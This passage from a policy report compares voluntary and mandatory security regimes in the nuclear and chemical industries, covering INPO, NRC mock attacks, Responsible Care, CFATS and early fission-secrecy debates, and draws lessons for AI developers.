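Even the thorough inspections could miss problems with equipment. In the summer of 1984 an NRC team examined the management of Davis-Besse, a plant in Ohio. The following year a series of equipment failures and operator errors disabled the system that supplied water to cool its reactor. The NRC replaced its management inspections with ones that also examined the hardware. INPO's evaluations had seemed a good substitute partly because they resembled the NRC's, but a private inspection that resembles the public one may miss the same things.

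The GAO's main complaint was about secrecy. The NRC normally published a notice when it found a problem that might affect several plants, and it issued about 90 a year. But about 12 times in two years it had decided against a notice because INPO had already warned the industry. INPO's warnings were confidential, so the public did not learn about these problems. One of them was a badly adjusted relief valve, which could disable a safety system. The GAO recommended that the NRC publish its notices whether or not INPO had issued a warning.

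INPO's officials told the auditors that publicity would make utilities less candid and encourage them to aim for the legal minimum. That is plausible, since few managers would invite a frank inspection if the results would be published. But keeping the results confidential means that people living near a plant cannot judge INPO's work for themselves and have to rely on the government inspectors who are allowed to read it.

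### Did INPO make reactors safer?

INPO reports that a typical plant in the early 1980s produced 63% of the electricity it could have made by running at full power all year. Its reactor shut down automatically about six times a year. By 2007 the median plant produced more than 91%, and most had no automatic shutdowns. Workers' radiation doses and accident rates had both fallen to about a seventh of their earlier levels.

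These figures don't show how much of the improvement is due to INPO. Every utility joined, so there are no non-members to compare them with. The NRC also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, operators gained experience, and some poor performers closed permanently. Owners had a commercial reason to make many of the same improvements, because a reactor that keeps shutting down earns less. That incentive grew from the late 1990s, when many states deregulated electricity and owners made more profit from each extra day of running.

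Wallace concludes from the same trends that self-regulation works. Rees's account of how executives responded to their grades and to one another is better evidence because it shows how INPO could have caused some of the improvement. But INPO was backed by a powerful regulator, so we cannot infer from this account how INPO would have done alone.

The figures also don't measure security. INPO evaluates plants on operations, maintenance, engineering, radiation protection, chemistry, training and broader matters such as leadership, so a plant could earn the top grade even if its guards were unable to stop an attack.

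### Relying on owners to guard uranium

Physicists tried to keep their work on fission secret before the Second World War, and the American government went much further after it. A 1946 law gave the government ownership of all fissile material. Companies could hold the material under licence from 1954, usually on lease from the government, and could own it from 1964. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which promoted and regulated the industry, imposed strict security on secret weapons work but had few rules about guards, locks or fences for ordinary private licensees.

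The AEC reasoned that companies would take care of such a costly material, particularly since they had to pay for whatever they lost, and that criminal penalties for theft would deter everyone else. The commission was relying on much the same private incentive that drives security spending in Gordon and Loeb's model.

A company's own loss from a theft of nuclear material was far smaller than the harm the theft could cause. In the mid-1960s, highly enriched uranium sold for roughly $12 a gram. The International Atomic Energy Agency treats 25 kilograms as enough for one weapon, an amount worth about $300,000 at that price. A company deciding whether to hire more guards had no financial reason to consider the damage such a weapon could do.

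The policy's most serious failure was at the Nuclear Materials and Equipment Corporation (NUMEC), which made reactor fuel in Apollo, Pennsylvania. In 1965 the AEC took inventory there and found that about 180 kilograms of highly enriched uranium had gone missing since the company began work. Known processing losses explained about half of it, but nobody could account for the rest, nearly 100 kilograms.

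NUMEC paid the government more than $1 million for the missing uranium. The financial penalty had worked as intended, but officials still did not know where the uranium was. Some at the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) came to believe that it had gone to Israel's weapons programme. Others thought it had escaped in waste or settled in pipes and filters, and workers later recovered some when they dismantled the plant. Several investigations ended without charges, and the company's founder always denied any diversion.

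A factory that handles powders and liquids never recovers every gram, so a thief could hide a theft among the ordinary losses. Charging for losses also cannot deter a holder who can sell the material for more than the charge.

After the discovery, the AEC tightened its rules on measuring and recording material and set up a separate office to oversee them. It also appointed an outside panel, which warned in 1967 that criminals or terrorists might try to steal material for a bomb. Rules on physical protection followed, and terrorist attacks abroad in the early 1970s made officials take the danger more seriously. By the mid-1970s, companies holding bomb-grade material had to use armed guards, barriers and searches. The price of uranium still gave them a reason to be careful, but the government no longer considered that enough.

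### How centrifuge designs reached Pakistan

State secrecy did not guarantee good security either. In 1970 Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands agreed to enrich uranium together using centrifuges, fast-spinning cylinders that separate its isotopes. The designs were secret because the same machines can enrich uranium for power stations or bombs. Their joint company, Urenco, depended on outside contractors, including an Amsterdam engineering laboratory called FDO.

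FDO hired a Pakistani metallurgist, Abdul Qadeer Khan, in 1972. The Dutch authorities had cleared him only for limited work, but in 1974 he spent more than two weeks at Urenco's plant in Almelo, helping translate German documents about an advanced centrifuge. He could move around the site with little supervision. A colleague, Frits Veerman, became suspicious and told his superiors, who did not stop Khan. FDO moved Khan to less sensitive work in the autumn of 1975, after Dutch officials grew worried.

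Khan left for Pakistan that December and did not return to the job. He took the designs and knew which European firms sold the parts. Pakistan built centrifuges based on the designs and tested nuclear weapons in 1998, and Khan's network sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. A Dutch court convicted him in his absence in 1983 of trying to obtain secrets, but an appeal court overturned the verdict because he had not properly received the summons. Ruud Lubbers, a former Dutch prime minister, later said that the CIA had asked the Netherlands to let Khan go so that the agency could watch him.

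The state had set the secrecy rules and vetted Khan. His employer and Urenco decided what he saw from day to day, and they let him see far more than the vetting had allowed for. Counting uranium more carefully would not have helped, since he was copying information. The best chance of stopping him came when an ordinary colleague noticed something odd, but neither the company nor the state made good use of it.

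### The attack a plant must be able to defeat

The NRC, which took over the AEC's regulatory work in 1975, decides what kind of attackers reactor owners must be able to defeat. It describes them in a "design basis threat", which includes their characteristics, equipment and tactics, according to the NRC's *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program for Commercial Power Reactors*, covering 2025. Reactor owners must stop sabotage that could release radiation. The two American companies licensed to process bomb-grade material must also prevent its theft.

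A design basis threat describes the attackers that a reactor owner must by law be able to defend against. RAND's security levels for AI developers are also based on the attacker, but they are voluntary. Each reactor owner plans guards, barriers and alarms for its own site, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission checks the plan. The exact threat is secret, so outsiders cannot tell whether it is realistic.

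The protection required of reactor owners also has an upper limit. Under a rule the AEC adopted in 1967, owners do not have to protect their plants against attack by an enemy of the United States, such as a foreign government. The military is responsible for defending against such attacks. In 2007 the NRC refused a citizens' group's request to make owners defend against air attacks, as C&EN's *Nuclear sites need not plan for air attack* reported. The NRC said other parts of the government dealt with airborne threats and owners already had to prepare for large fires and explosions.

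After the attacks of September 2001, the NRC tightened security through binding orders, which it could issue faster than new regulations. Orders in 2002 required immediate improvements. Orders in 2003 covered staff vetting and guards' training and working hours, and set a tougher design basis threat with a larger attacking force. Regulations in 2007 made similar requirements permanent.

The industry still influenced the standard. The GAO reported in 2006 that the NRC had removed some weapons from a draft of the new threat standard after companies objected. The GAO did not establish that cost was the reason, but it said the process made it look as if the NRC had considered what companies could afford to defend against as well as what terrorists might do. Pressure from the firms that have to pay for a government standard can weaken it, but only through an official decision that auditors can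 later examine.

### Mock attacks

In 1991 the NRC began testing plants with "force-on-force" exercises. A team carrying laser-equipped weapons tries to reach and "destroy" enough equipment to make the reactor overheat, while the plant's guards try to stop it. By 1998 the agency had tested 57 of the 68 plants then operating. The attackers won at 27 of them, even though the owners knew the test was coming and had strengthened their defences beforehand. These figures come from *The NRC is Regulating Nuclear Security like it's September 10, 2001* (Lyman, 2026). Lyman works for the Union of Concerned Scientists and has campaigned for stricter security for decades.

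INPO's safety figures had improved greatly by then, so well-run reactors were not necessarily well guarded. According to Lyman, the embarrassed industry persuaded the NRC to end the exercises in the summer of 1998. David Orrik, the former Navy SEAL who led the exercises, filed an internal protest, and the NRC resumed them after the dispute reached the press. The industry then proposed to run the exercises itself while the NRC watched. Lyman says the NRC was about to agree when the September 2001 attacks made that politically impossible.

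The NRC restarted its programme of mock attacks in a stronger form in 2004 but let the industry's lobbying group arrange the attackers. The group hired Wackenhut, which already guarded about half of the country's nuclear plants. At many sites the company would be testing its own guards, and it could lose a contract if the attackers won. Earlier that year, the Energy Department's inspector general had reported that Wackenhut guards at a government weapons plant in Tennessee saw details of mock attacks before a 2003 test.

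The NRC said it would set standards for the mock attackers and supervise them closely. Congress wanted more assurance, and in 2005 it required the agency to conduct force-on-force exercises at least every three years and to "mitigate any potential conflict of interest" that could affect the results.

Exercises cannot show how guards behave when nobody is testing them. In March 2007 a former Wackenhut manager wrote to the NRC that guards at Peach Bottom were sleeping on duty. The agency passed the complaint to the plant's owner, Exelon, which investigated but did not confirm it. That September a television station broadcast a guard's video of his colleagues asleep. Exelon ended its contract with Wackenhut, and the NRC had to explain why it had let Exelon investigate the complaint itself.

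Results have improved since the 1990s. Lyman puts the failure rate in recent years at 5% to 10%. In 2025 the NRC ran 33 exercises, almost all at power plants, and rated 30 effective, one marginal and two ineffective. These exercises are the nuclear industry's closest thing to direct evidence of security, although the attackers use only the tactics in the design basis threat and the guards know roughly when to expect them.

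Plants seem to have improved because of the tests, the tougher rules or both. The NRC gave a failed exercise its mildest grade, a finding of "very low safety significance", and required the owner to correct the weakness. Managers may have cared more about being seen to lose to the government's mock attackers than about the formal penalty.

### The changes of 2025 and 2026

In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to revise its security rules to reduce unnecessary burdens and focus on credible risks. The agency's staff responded in February 2026 with NRC's *Recommendations for Revising the Security Baseline Inspection Program* (2026), which proposed cutting the hours spent directly on routine security inspections by about half. The staff also wanted to give plants a bigger part in planning mock attacks. They planned to cap the difficulty of each attack using a scoring method that the industry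 was developing and the staff would have to approve.

But the staff wanted the NRC to keep running the exercises, and to run two at each plant every three years. They argued that a single exercise might end quickly or test only one line of attack. The commissioners rejected this plan in April. NRC's *Staff Requirements* (2026) keeps one exercise per inspection. After the current three-year cycle ends in 2028, the plants would run the exercises and the agency would observe. The agency would also stop supplying the attackers and their equipment. Lyman points out that the staff had not offered the commissioners this option. The new arrangement closely resembles what the industry proposed before September 2001.

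Jeremy Groom, a senior NRC official, defended the change in Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026). He said the NRC will still choose the target inside the plant, and plant staff will make the attacks more realistic because they know their buildings best. The agency will also stop labelling exercises effective or ineffective, so that both sides focus on learning. NRC's *Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Security Inspection Program* (2026) adds that the agency will keep the right to approve each scenario.

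Groom has a point about learning, because a manager who fears a public failure may avoid difficult exercises. INPO made a similar argument for keeping its grades confidential. But INPO still grades plants and tells their chief executives the results. If the NRC drops its labels, the public will also lose the yearly count of failed exercises, one of its few measures of whether plant security is improving.

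The NRC told Reuters that moving from pass-or-fail tests to training greatly reduces the conflict of interest. Lyman replied that plant managers would stage a "dog-and-pony show" while the agency looked on (Gardner, 2026). He also doubts that the plan satisfies the 2005 law. The NRC's best legal argument is that the law lets it decide which steps against conflicts of interest are necessary, but it would have more trouble arguing that watching a company's exercise counts as conducting one.

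The agency also justified the change by pointing to the strong security already in place at American plants, which is the weak claim again. In 1982 the NRC cut its management inspections after watching a private body do the same work better, but in 2026 it decided to hand over the mock attacks based on plants' results when the government ran them. Those results do not show how well plants will prepare once they help to plan the attacks and supply the attackers.

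The commissioners told staff to adjust oversight promptly if performance declines, but staff will have to detect the decline with fewer inspections. New inspection procedures took effect on 1 July 2026, and cybersecurity inspections now take place every three years instead of every two.

In June the NRC proposed a wider rewrite of its security regulations. It would replace many detailed requirements with goals that each plant could meet in its own way. The agency says that the current rules reflect past threats and technologies and that the new ones would let plants adopt better methods (NRC 2026). Lyman objects in particular to a new definition of sabotage. He says that under it, attackers could cause a meltdown as bad as Three Mile Island without the agency counting it as radiological sabotage, because the expected radiation doses to the public would be acceptable.

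NRC's *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026) estimates that its proposed rule changes would save between $561 million and $1.01 billion over 30 years, depending on the discount rate, with nearly all of the savings going to the industry. That is a little under $1 million a year for each of the country's fifty-odd plant sites. The savings are worth having if the current requirements are useless, but they are small compared with the cost of one successful attack. Public comments on the proposal were due by 27 July.

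In February the NRC also dropped three proposed rules that would have strengthened security for spent fuel and a future waste repository, as Nuclear News' *NRC ends work on three proposed rules for securing spent fuel* (2026) reports. Its requirement that designers of new reactors assess the effects of a large aircraft hitting the plant will lapse in April 2027 unless the NRC extends it, according to Nuclear News' *NRC moves forward with sunset of aircraft impact assessment rule* (2026).

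### Why the state kept control of security

The government enforced a legal minimum for running reactors and left the pursuit of excellence beyond it mostly to the industry. It let companies choose their security methods, but it never let them decide who could hold bomb-grade material, and since the 1970s it has not let them decide which attackers to prepare for. Companies were never responsible for defending against foreign armies.

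Money partly explains the difference. A reactor accident destroys the owner's own plant, while stolen uranium cost NUMEC only its price. Sabotage falls between the two because it would ruin the owner as well as harm the neighbours. Owners therefore have a strong interest in preventing it, yet nearly half failed the mock attacks of the 1990s.

Lack of experience with attacks probably explains much of that failure. Reactors often have small faults, which engineers can learn from and INPO can use to tell good plants from bad ones. Terrorists have hardly ever attacked American reactors, so managers can easily believe their guards are good enough, and managers at other utilities are no better placed to correct them. The government also has intelligence about possible attackers that it cannot share freely with companies.

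Mock attacks made up for the lack of experience with real ones. They let plants learn from failures and helped the regulator judge whether to believe what owners told it. Companies could run such tests honestly, and some may run harder ones than the NRC did. But if a plant wins every exercise after 2028, the regulator will need its own mock attackers to find out whether the guards are excellent or the opponents were easy.

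## Chemical plants

Responsible Care, the chemical industry's main voluntary programme, covered only some companies, so economists have estimated what membership achieved by comparing members with non-members. This was impossible for INPO because every American reactor owner joined. Chemical plants also allow a comparison over time, because the federal government imposed security rules on the most dangerous plants in 2007 and Congress let them lapse in July 2023, leaving owners to decide how much security to keep.

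### What companies promised after Bhopal

In December 1984, gas leaked from a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed thousands of people. The company soon had another leak, at a plant in West Virginia. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% to 14%. The industry's own polls found that only people living within a few miles of a plant distinguished one chemical company from another, so accidents at careless firms also hurt the reputations of careful ones.

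The Chemical Manufacturers Association, the industry's main trade body, adopted Responsible Care in the late 1980s and required all its members to take part. Basta, writing in the trade magazine *Chemical Processing*, mentions the view that the industry was trying to "head off an avalanche of regulation".

Members accepted ten principles and six codes, which contained more than 100 management practices covering areas such as pollution, process safety and emergencies. King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), point out that the codes set out what companies had to do but not what they had to achieve. For example, the pollution code required "ongoing reduction" of waste but gave no amount, so a company could have complied by using less paper in its offices.

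Companies also assessed their own progress each year and sent the association the results, signed by the chief executive. The association could expel a persistent offender but had never done so. It later began contacting slow members to offer help, an approach that one of its board members called a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". It avoided punishing members partly because antitrust law limits how far competitors can punish one another. From 1996 members could volunteer for a review by their peers, but the reviewers looked at management systems and did not report emissions or breaches of the law. INPO, by contrast, sent its own inspectors and was backed by a regulator that could close a plant.

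### Did members pollute less?

King and Lenox took their data from the Toxic Release Inventory, a federal register to which all but the smallest manufacturing plants must report their emissions of listed chemicals. They studied 3,606 chemical plants owned by about 1,500 companies between 1987 and 1996. By the end of that period, 160 companies belonged to Responsible Care, and members owned about a third of the plants. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much as a pound of isopropyl alcohol. They then compared each plant's emissions with an estimate of what a plant of its size in the same branch of the industry would normally emit.

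Companies were more likely to join the programme if they had large chemical businesses and well-known names, or if their plants polluted more than similar plants elsewhere. Members then improved more slowly than non-members. After 1990, the average non-member's yearly rate of cutting emissions was about 11 percentage points higher than in the late 1980s, while the average member's was only about 2 points higher.

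King and Lenox suspected that companies were joining Responsible Care opportunistically. A company that had changed very little could still look responsible by joining, and membership might help it argue after an accident that it had followed accepted practice. They also suggested that the program may have led campaigners to concentrate on companies outside it.

But members and non-members may have differed in ways that had nothing to do with the programme. A simple comparison would make Responsible Care look worse than it was if companies joined because they had unusual difficulty cutting pollution and wanted advice, and better if they joined because they were about to clean up anyway. King and Lenox tried to account for lasting differences between companies. When they did, the gap between members and non-members in their main comparison, which covered the years after 1990, was no longer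 statistically significant. That test relied on the few companies that joined or left in those years, so it could easily have missed a real effect.

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, looked instead for reasons for a company to join that had nothing to do with the plant they were studying. An earlier draft, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, gives the example of Dow Chemical. If officials in New Jersey press Dow to clean up a plant there, joining Responsible Care costs Dow less, because it has to do some of the work anyway. Dow's plant in Louisiana then belongs to a member too, although nobody has put new pressure on it. If plants like this one pollute more or less than similar plants owned by non-members, the programme is more likely to be the cause of the difference.

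Their final study covered 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 companies between 1988 and 2001. They estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with statistically equivalent plants whose owners did not belong. Pollution from all the plants was falling by about 4% a year, so a member's plant was nearly four years behind an equivalent non-member's plant.

The method assumes that pressure in New Jersey affects the Louisiana plant only through membership. But Dow might copy its New Jersey improvements in Louisiana, which would make Responsible Care look better than it was, or pay for them by postponing work in Louisiana, which would make the program look worse. The size of the estimate also depends on how it is calculated. The draft, which used fewer plants and measured pollution relative to a plant's workforce, found no average improvement among members,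 and only some versions of its calculation showed a 7% to 9% increase in pollution. The evidence that Responsible Care failed to reduce pollution is therefore stronger than the evidence that the program increased it.

The same two economists found a much better result for accidents. In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013) studied 2,963 plants over the same years and estimated that membership prevented about three accidents a year for every 100 plants, a reduction of 69%. When they matched members' plants with similar plants outside the programme, the estimate fell to 0.66 accidents per 100 plants. Even that smaller reduction would have saved $180 million a year.

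The difference may exist because an explosion wrecks the owner's plant and gets into the news, while ordinary emissions mostly harm the neighbours. Companies already wanted fewer accidents, so they had good reason to use what they learned from other members. For security the incentives are mixed, as in the nuclear industry, because sabotage would ruin the plant but most of the harm from stolen chemicals would fall on people elsewhere.

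### Outside certification

The association, by then called the American Chemistry Council, announced an overhaul of Responsible Care in 2002. According to *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, 2013), a draft of a study published later, government rules covered 13% of the programme's original activities in 1988 and 75% by 2002. The programme had not prevented regulation, if that was the industry's aim, though it may have delayed it.

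Most importantly, independent audits replaced self-assessment. From 2005, auditors visited each company's headquarters and plants to certify its management system. All members had to pass by the end of 2007 and renew the certificate every three years. Critics of self-assessment had wanted this reform, and King and Lenox had hoped it would finally make the programme work.

Two studies found that third-party certification had no statistically discernible effect on chemical plants' pollution or accidents. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and compared the change in members' emissions after certification with the change at other plants. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) studied accidents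 at 1,136 plants over the same years.

These results do not rule out a small benefit, and by 2005 the law already required much of what the auditors checked. But the auditors certified only that a company had a system for setting environmental goals, pursuing them and reviewing its progress, so a company with modest goals could pass. The yearly outside check on whether Anthropic follows its own procedures has a similar limit.

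Certification also did not make the association more willing to punish members. In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King argues that effective programmes need impartial checks and outside pressure, either from campaigners or the threat of regulation. Responsible Care gained the checks after 2002, when much of the regulation its members had feared was already in force.

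### The Security Code of 2002

None of these economists measured security. King and Lenox could do their study only because American law makes plants report their emissions, and they thought similar research would be almost impossible in many other industries. Nobody publishes comparable figures on how easily an intruder could get into a chemical plant.

After the September 2001 attacks, officials worried that terrorists would blow up a chemical plant near a city or steal ingredients for a weapon. In June 2002 the American Chemistry Council added a Security Code to Responsible Care. Members had to rank their plants by risk, look for weaknesses, fix them on a schedule, and have outsiders confirm that the improvements had been made. In The Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (October 2002), an industry spokesman responded to Lenox's criticism of Responsible Care by citing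 this "mandatory security program with third-party verification."

The outside checks were narrow. A local police or fire official could confirm that a company had built the fence it promised, but did not have to judge whether the company had identified the right weaknesses or whether a fence would fix them.

The code was also mandatory only for council members. Most chemical companies did not belong, and many businesses that store dangerous chemicals, such as farm suppliers, do not make them. A terrorist looking for chlorine or fertiliser could choose a site that was not bound by the code, so security again depended on the weakest firm.

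This gap in coverage was a major reason Congress stepped in. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) at first relied on voluntary efforts, but by 2005 it was telling Congress that they would not be enough. The council also came to support a federal law, because its members had paid for improvements that their competitors could avoid. In October 2006 Congress gave the department power to regulate high-risk plants, and the department set up the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS) the following year. Mitch and colleagues found that the founders of all seven security regimes they studied, including the ones that industries ran themselves, believed market forces alone would not produce adequate protection.

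### How a plant went through CFATS

A company that stored chlorine, for example, first had to compare its stock with a federal list of more than 300 "chemicals of interest", each with a threshold quantity. If it held more than the threshold, it had to report this to the department. Officials then judged how much harm an attack on the site could do, based mainly on the quantity and concentration of the chemicals there. Most sites had to do nothing further. According to GAO's *Chemical Security* (2026), about 3,200 of the country's 45,000 chemical facilities, or 7%, counted as high-risk in 2023.

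Officials placed each high-risk plant in one of four tiers, with stricter expectations for the higher ones. Owners could often avoid the burden by keeping less of the chemical on site, which also made the plant a less useful target.

The owner of a high-risk plant then wrote a security plan to meet 18 standards, in areas such as fences, access control, staff checks and cybersecurity. The standards described results and left the methods to the owner. Congress had forbidden the department to reject a plan just for lacking a particular measure, so officials could not turn down a plan that met the standard with cameras instead of guards. Once the department approved the plan, the owner had to follow it. Inspectors were supposed to return every two years, and they could order improvements if the plant fell short. An owner who ignored an order risked a fine or closure.

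CFATS was therefore close to the enforced self-regulation that Ayres and Braithwaite proposed. Mitch and colleagues propose much the same sequence as CFATS as one option for AI. A developer of a high-risk model would register it, receive a risk tier, submit a security plan and undergo inspection.

The plant also had to check whether anyone with access to its sensitive areas had links to terrorism. A company can look up an applicant's criminal record, but it cannot search the government's terrorist watchlist. From 2015 the department therefore let owners submit names and dates of birth for checking, or rely on a badge from another federal programme that had already vetted the person. The department kept checking the submitted names for as long as those people had access. By July 2023 it was checking about 500,000 people, at a cost of about $1 per person per year.

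Over the life of the programme, these checks identified 13 people on the watchlist out of half a million checked. Being on the list does not prove that someone was planning an attack. But the checks were cheap, and at some plants a single insider could do enormous damage. The checks may also have deterred people from applying, though nobody could count how many.

### Weaknesses of the compulsory programme

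CFATS depended on owners to report their own chemicals. In April 2013 a fertiliser depot in the town of West, Texas, caught fire and exploded, killing 15 people. The depot had held far more ammonium nitrate than the reporting threshold, but the owner had never reported it and the department did not know that the site existed. The legal reporting requirement had been no more effective than the Security Code in identifying this company.

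Congress had also left gaps. It exempted water-treatment works, for example, although many store chlorine. The department approved its first security plans only in 2012, five years after the programme began.

In 2020 the GAO found that the programme's cybersecurity guidance for owners was more than ten years old, and that officials had no regular process for reviewing it. An owner who followed the guidance could have passed an inspection with defences designed for the threats of 2009.

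HSToday's *DHS Should Take Actions to Measure Reduction in Chemical Facility Vulnerability* covers an earlier GAO report, which found that department officials did not measure how much a plant's vulnerability fell after it had carried out its plan and inspectors had checked it. The GAO also found that fire crews might lack information about more than 200 of the chemicals the programme covered.

However, inspectors found alarm systems that nobody was monitoring, badly labelled hazardous chemicals and missing background checks. Some plants had let their security slip even though their owners knew that an inspector would come.

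### What happened when the law lapsed

Congress had only authorised CFATS for limited periods. In July 2023 the House of Representatives voted 409 to 1 to extend it, but Senator Rand Paul blocked a quick vote in the Senate and the authority expired on 28 July. Three years later the programme had not resumed, according to CBRNE Central's *Chemical Plant Security Program Remains Lapsed Three Years After Single Senate Objection*.

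The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the part of DHS that ran the programme, lost almost all its power over the plants at once.

| | Under CFATS | After July 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Finding dangerous sites | Owners had to report their chemicals | CISA cannot require reports |
| Choosing security measures | Owners had to meet 18 standards | Owners decide for themselves |
| Inspection | About 160 visits a month | Only at the owner's request |
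| Vetting for terrorist links | About 500,000 people, continuously | No checks through CISA |
| Enforcement | Orders and penalties | None |

CISA moved staff to ChemLock, a free voluntary service it had started as a pilot in 2021. The owner of any site with dangerous chemicals can ask ChemLock for advice, training, practice exercises or a visit from a security expert. CISA can do nothing if the owner ignores the advice, as Quartz reported soon after the lapse.

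CISA has not published how many plants use ChemLock, but in a 2026 federal notice, summarised by PolicyRisk, it forecast about 450 requests for ChemLock services a year. Under CFATS it had carried out about 1,900 inspections a year. Even if every request led to a visit, CISA would make fewer than a quarter as many visits. Owners who ask for help are also likely to be those who already take security seriously, so ChemLock probably misses many of the plants that most need a visit.

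The voluntary service then shrank as well. Between September 2024 and September 2025, the number of CISA staff working on chemical security fell from 214 to 52. GAO found that the agency had stopped most on-site assessments, although it still offered training and guidance. Chemical Facility Security News (2026), a specialist blog, reported in January that the administration's budget plan would eliminate ChemLock. The blog had proposed incentives to get more companies to use the service, in the hope that it would replace some of what CFATS had done.

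After the loss of staff, representatives of six chemical companies and three trade associations told the GAO that they no longer knew whom to call at CISA. When an illegal campfire outside one plant had earlier spread to the perimeter fence, the company's CISA contact quickly brought together the police, the fire brigade, social services and the railway that owned the land next door. The company said it would not otherwise have known whom to call. Owners also said they had been able to discuss their weaknesses frankly, without fear of punishment, with officials they had known for years. That counts against the common worry that companies will hide problems from anyone who can penalise them.

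### Did security get worse?

Nobody knows how the lapse has affected security across the industry. CISA told the GAO in June 2026 that it had not assessed this. Its officials believed that plants had lost protection against terrorism, and they passed on companies' warnings that ending the programme was a significant risk. But neither the officials nor the companies offered measurements of how security at the plants had changed.

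The GAO tried to examine the old inspection records and found that CISA no longer kept them in a usable form. Even if inspectors returned now, it would be hard to compare a plant's security with its security in 2023. CISA last completed an assessment of risks to the industry in 2015. It finished drafting a new one in February 2025 but put it on hold while the administration reviewed the policy that called for it.

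The absence of a major attack since the lapse is weak evidence that owners have kept up their security, because terrorists rarely attacked American chemical plants before it either. Owners have little reason to remove fences and cameras they have already paid for. The protections most likely to fade first are those that require money or effort every month, such as monitoring alarms and training new guards, and their decline might not be visible from outside the plant. Officials may also be unaware of companies that have started storing dangerous chemicals since July 2023, and nobody has required those companies to write security plans.

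The timing also makes the lapse an imperfect test of voluntary security. For the first year or so, owners were no longer under compulsion but could still get help from a fully staffed agency. In 2025 they lost much of that help too. If researchers find that security has declined, they will have to work out how much each change contributed.

Only the loss of vetting is beyond dispute, because companies have no way to replace it. CISA and all the companies and associations that the GAO interviewed named it as the most serious problem since the lapse. The GAO chose these companies partly for their experience with CFATS, and it cautions that their views may not represent the whole industry. Still, these companies are asking for part of a regulation to be restored, which is unusual for regulated firms.

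In September 2026 the GAO recommended that CISA find a way for plants to voluntarily have their staff checked. The department rejected the recommendation, arguing that it no longer had the legal framework that CFATS had worked under. CISA officials had also warned that far more than 3,200 plants might want to take part, that the number could change from year to year, and that the agency would have to protect a great deal of personal information. The GAO replied that CISA could limit the size of the scheme and ask Congress for any power it lacked.

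Mitch and colleagues suggest offering AI developers access to government vetting as a way to help them without regulating them. The government had built such a service for chemical plants and run it for eight years at little cost, but it declined to offer the service without a law that also imposed requirements on the companies.

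## Withholding research and screening customers

Scientists who publish their results and companies that sell to the public must decide what to withhold and from whom, unlike owners of reactors and chemical plants, who guard things they mean to keep. Nuclear physicists tried to agree on what to withhold in 1939 and succeeded a year later, when war had made the danger obvious. In 1981 a group of American academics proposed a voluntary review of cryptography papers. The largest makers of synthetic DNA have screened orders and customers since 2009, and major American producers now want Congress to make their competitors do the same.

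### Szilard's proposal and Joliot's refusal

When a neutron splits a uranium atom, a process called fission, the atom releases energy and more neutrons. If enough of these split other atoms, they start a chain reaction, which can drive a power station or a bomb. The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard thought of chain reactions in 1933, five years before anyone discovered fission. In 1935 he suggested that nuclear physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only with one another. According to *Scientists with a secret* (Weart, 1976), leading British physicists thought his chain reaction unworkable and found the idea of scientific secrecy alien.

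News of fission reached Szilard in New York in January 1939. He asked Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, to keep work on it secret, and Fermi answered "Nuts!" Both men wanted to be cautious, but Fermi took this to mean playing down an unlikely danger, while Szilard took it to mean assuming that a chain reaction would work and taking precautions.

In February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot in Paris that he might later cable a request for secrecy. No cable came for weeks, and in March Joliot's group published its discovery that fission releases neutrons. The Columbia physicists, who had found the same thing, sent their papers to the *Physical Review* on 16 March, the day after German troops invaded what was left of Czechoslovakia. Within days Szilard and Edward Teller persuaded Fermi to accept a majority decision, and he asked the journal to delay printing.

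Szilard and his friends then cabled a fuller plan to Paris. Physicists would keep sending papers to journals, so that the date of receipt would prove who had made a discovery first, but the journals would not print them until the danger had passed. Meanwhile, laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts. Two prominent British physicists promised support, and a competing laboratory in Washington agreed to hold back its papers. Niels Bohr also agreed, although he doubted that anyone could keep important results from military experts. The French were the main group that had not agreed.

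Joliot replied in early April that the proposal was reasonable but came too late, then said he would publish. The American government's official history of the bomb, Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, attributes his refusal to a single published letter. Weart found several reasons. Joliot disliked secrecy on principle. His group might have trouble raising money for work on nuclear power if others published first, and it did not expect every competitor to keep to an unprecedented pact promoted, as far as the group knew, by two refugees. An American news service had mistakenly described the Washington laboratory's results as the same discovery, which made the French think the main facts were already leaking out. They also doubted that manuscripts passed around four countries would stay out of Germany and the Soviet Union.

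Secrecy would also have changed how the physicists worked. In the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *World War II*, a member of the French team recalls that his team and Fermi built on each other's published results, "a kind of collaboration by publication".

Joliot's next paper appeared on 22 April and estimated that each fission releases three or four neutrons. The true figure is about 2.5, but the estimate convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility. Scientists in Britain and Germany alerted their governments, which began to support research. The Columbia group saw no point in keeping quiet alone and let the *Physical Review* print its papers.

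Full agreement might have delayed those government programmes, but it could not have hidden the basic idea. According to *Nuclear Fission* (Badash, Hodes and Tiddens, 1986), it was common knowledge in 1939 that an immensely destructive bomb had come closer.

### The review committee of 1940

After war broke out in September 1939, scientists in France, Britain and Germany stopped publishing on fission, but the Americans kept publishing. Szilard asked a government committee on uranium to act on secrecy. In April 1940, an admiral at one of its meetings suggested that the scientists censor themselves. Szilard had also proposed extra pay for young physicists who gave up publications, because they still had to build their reputations.

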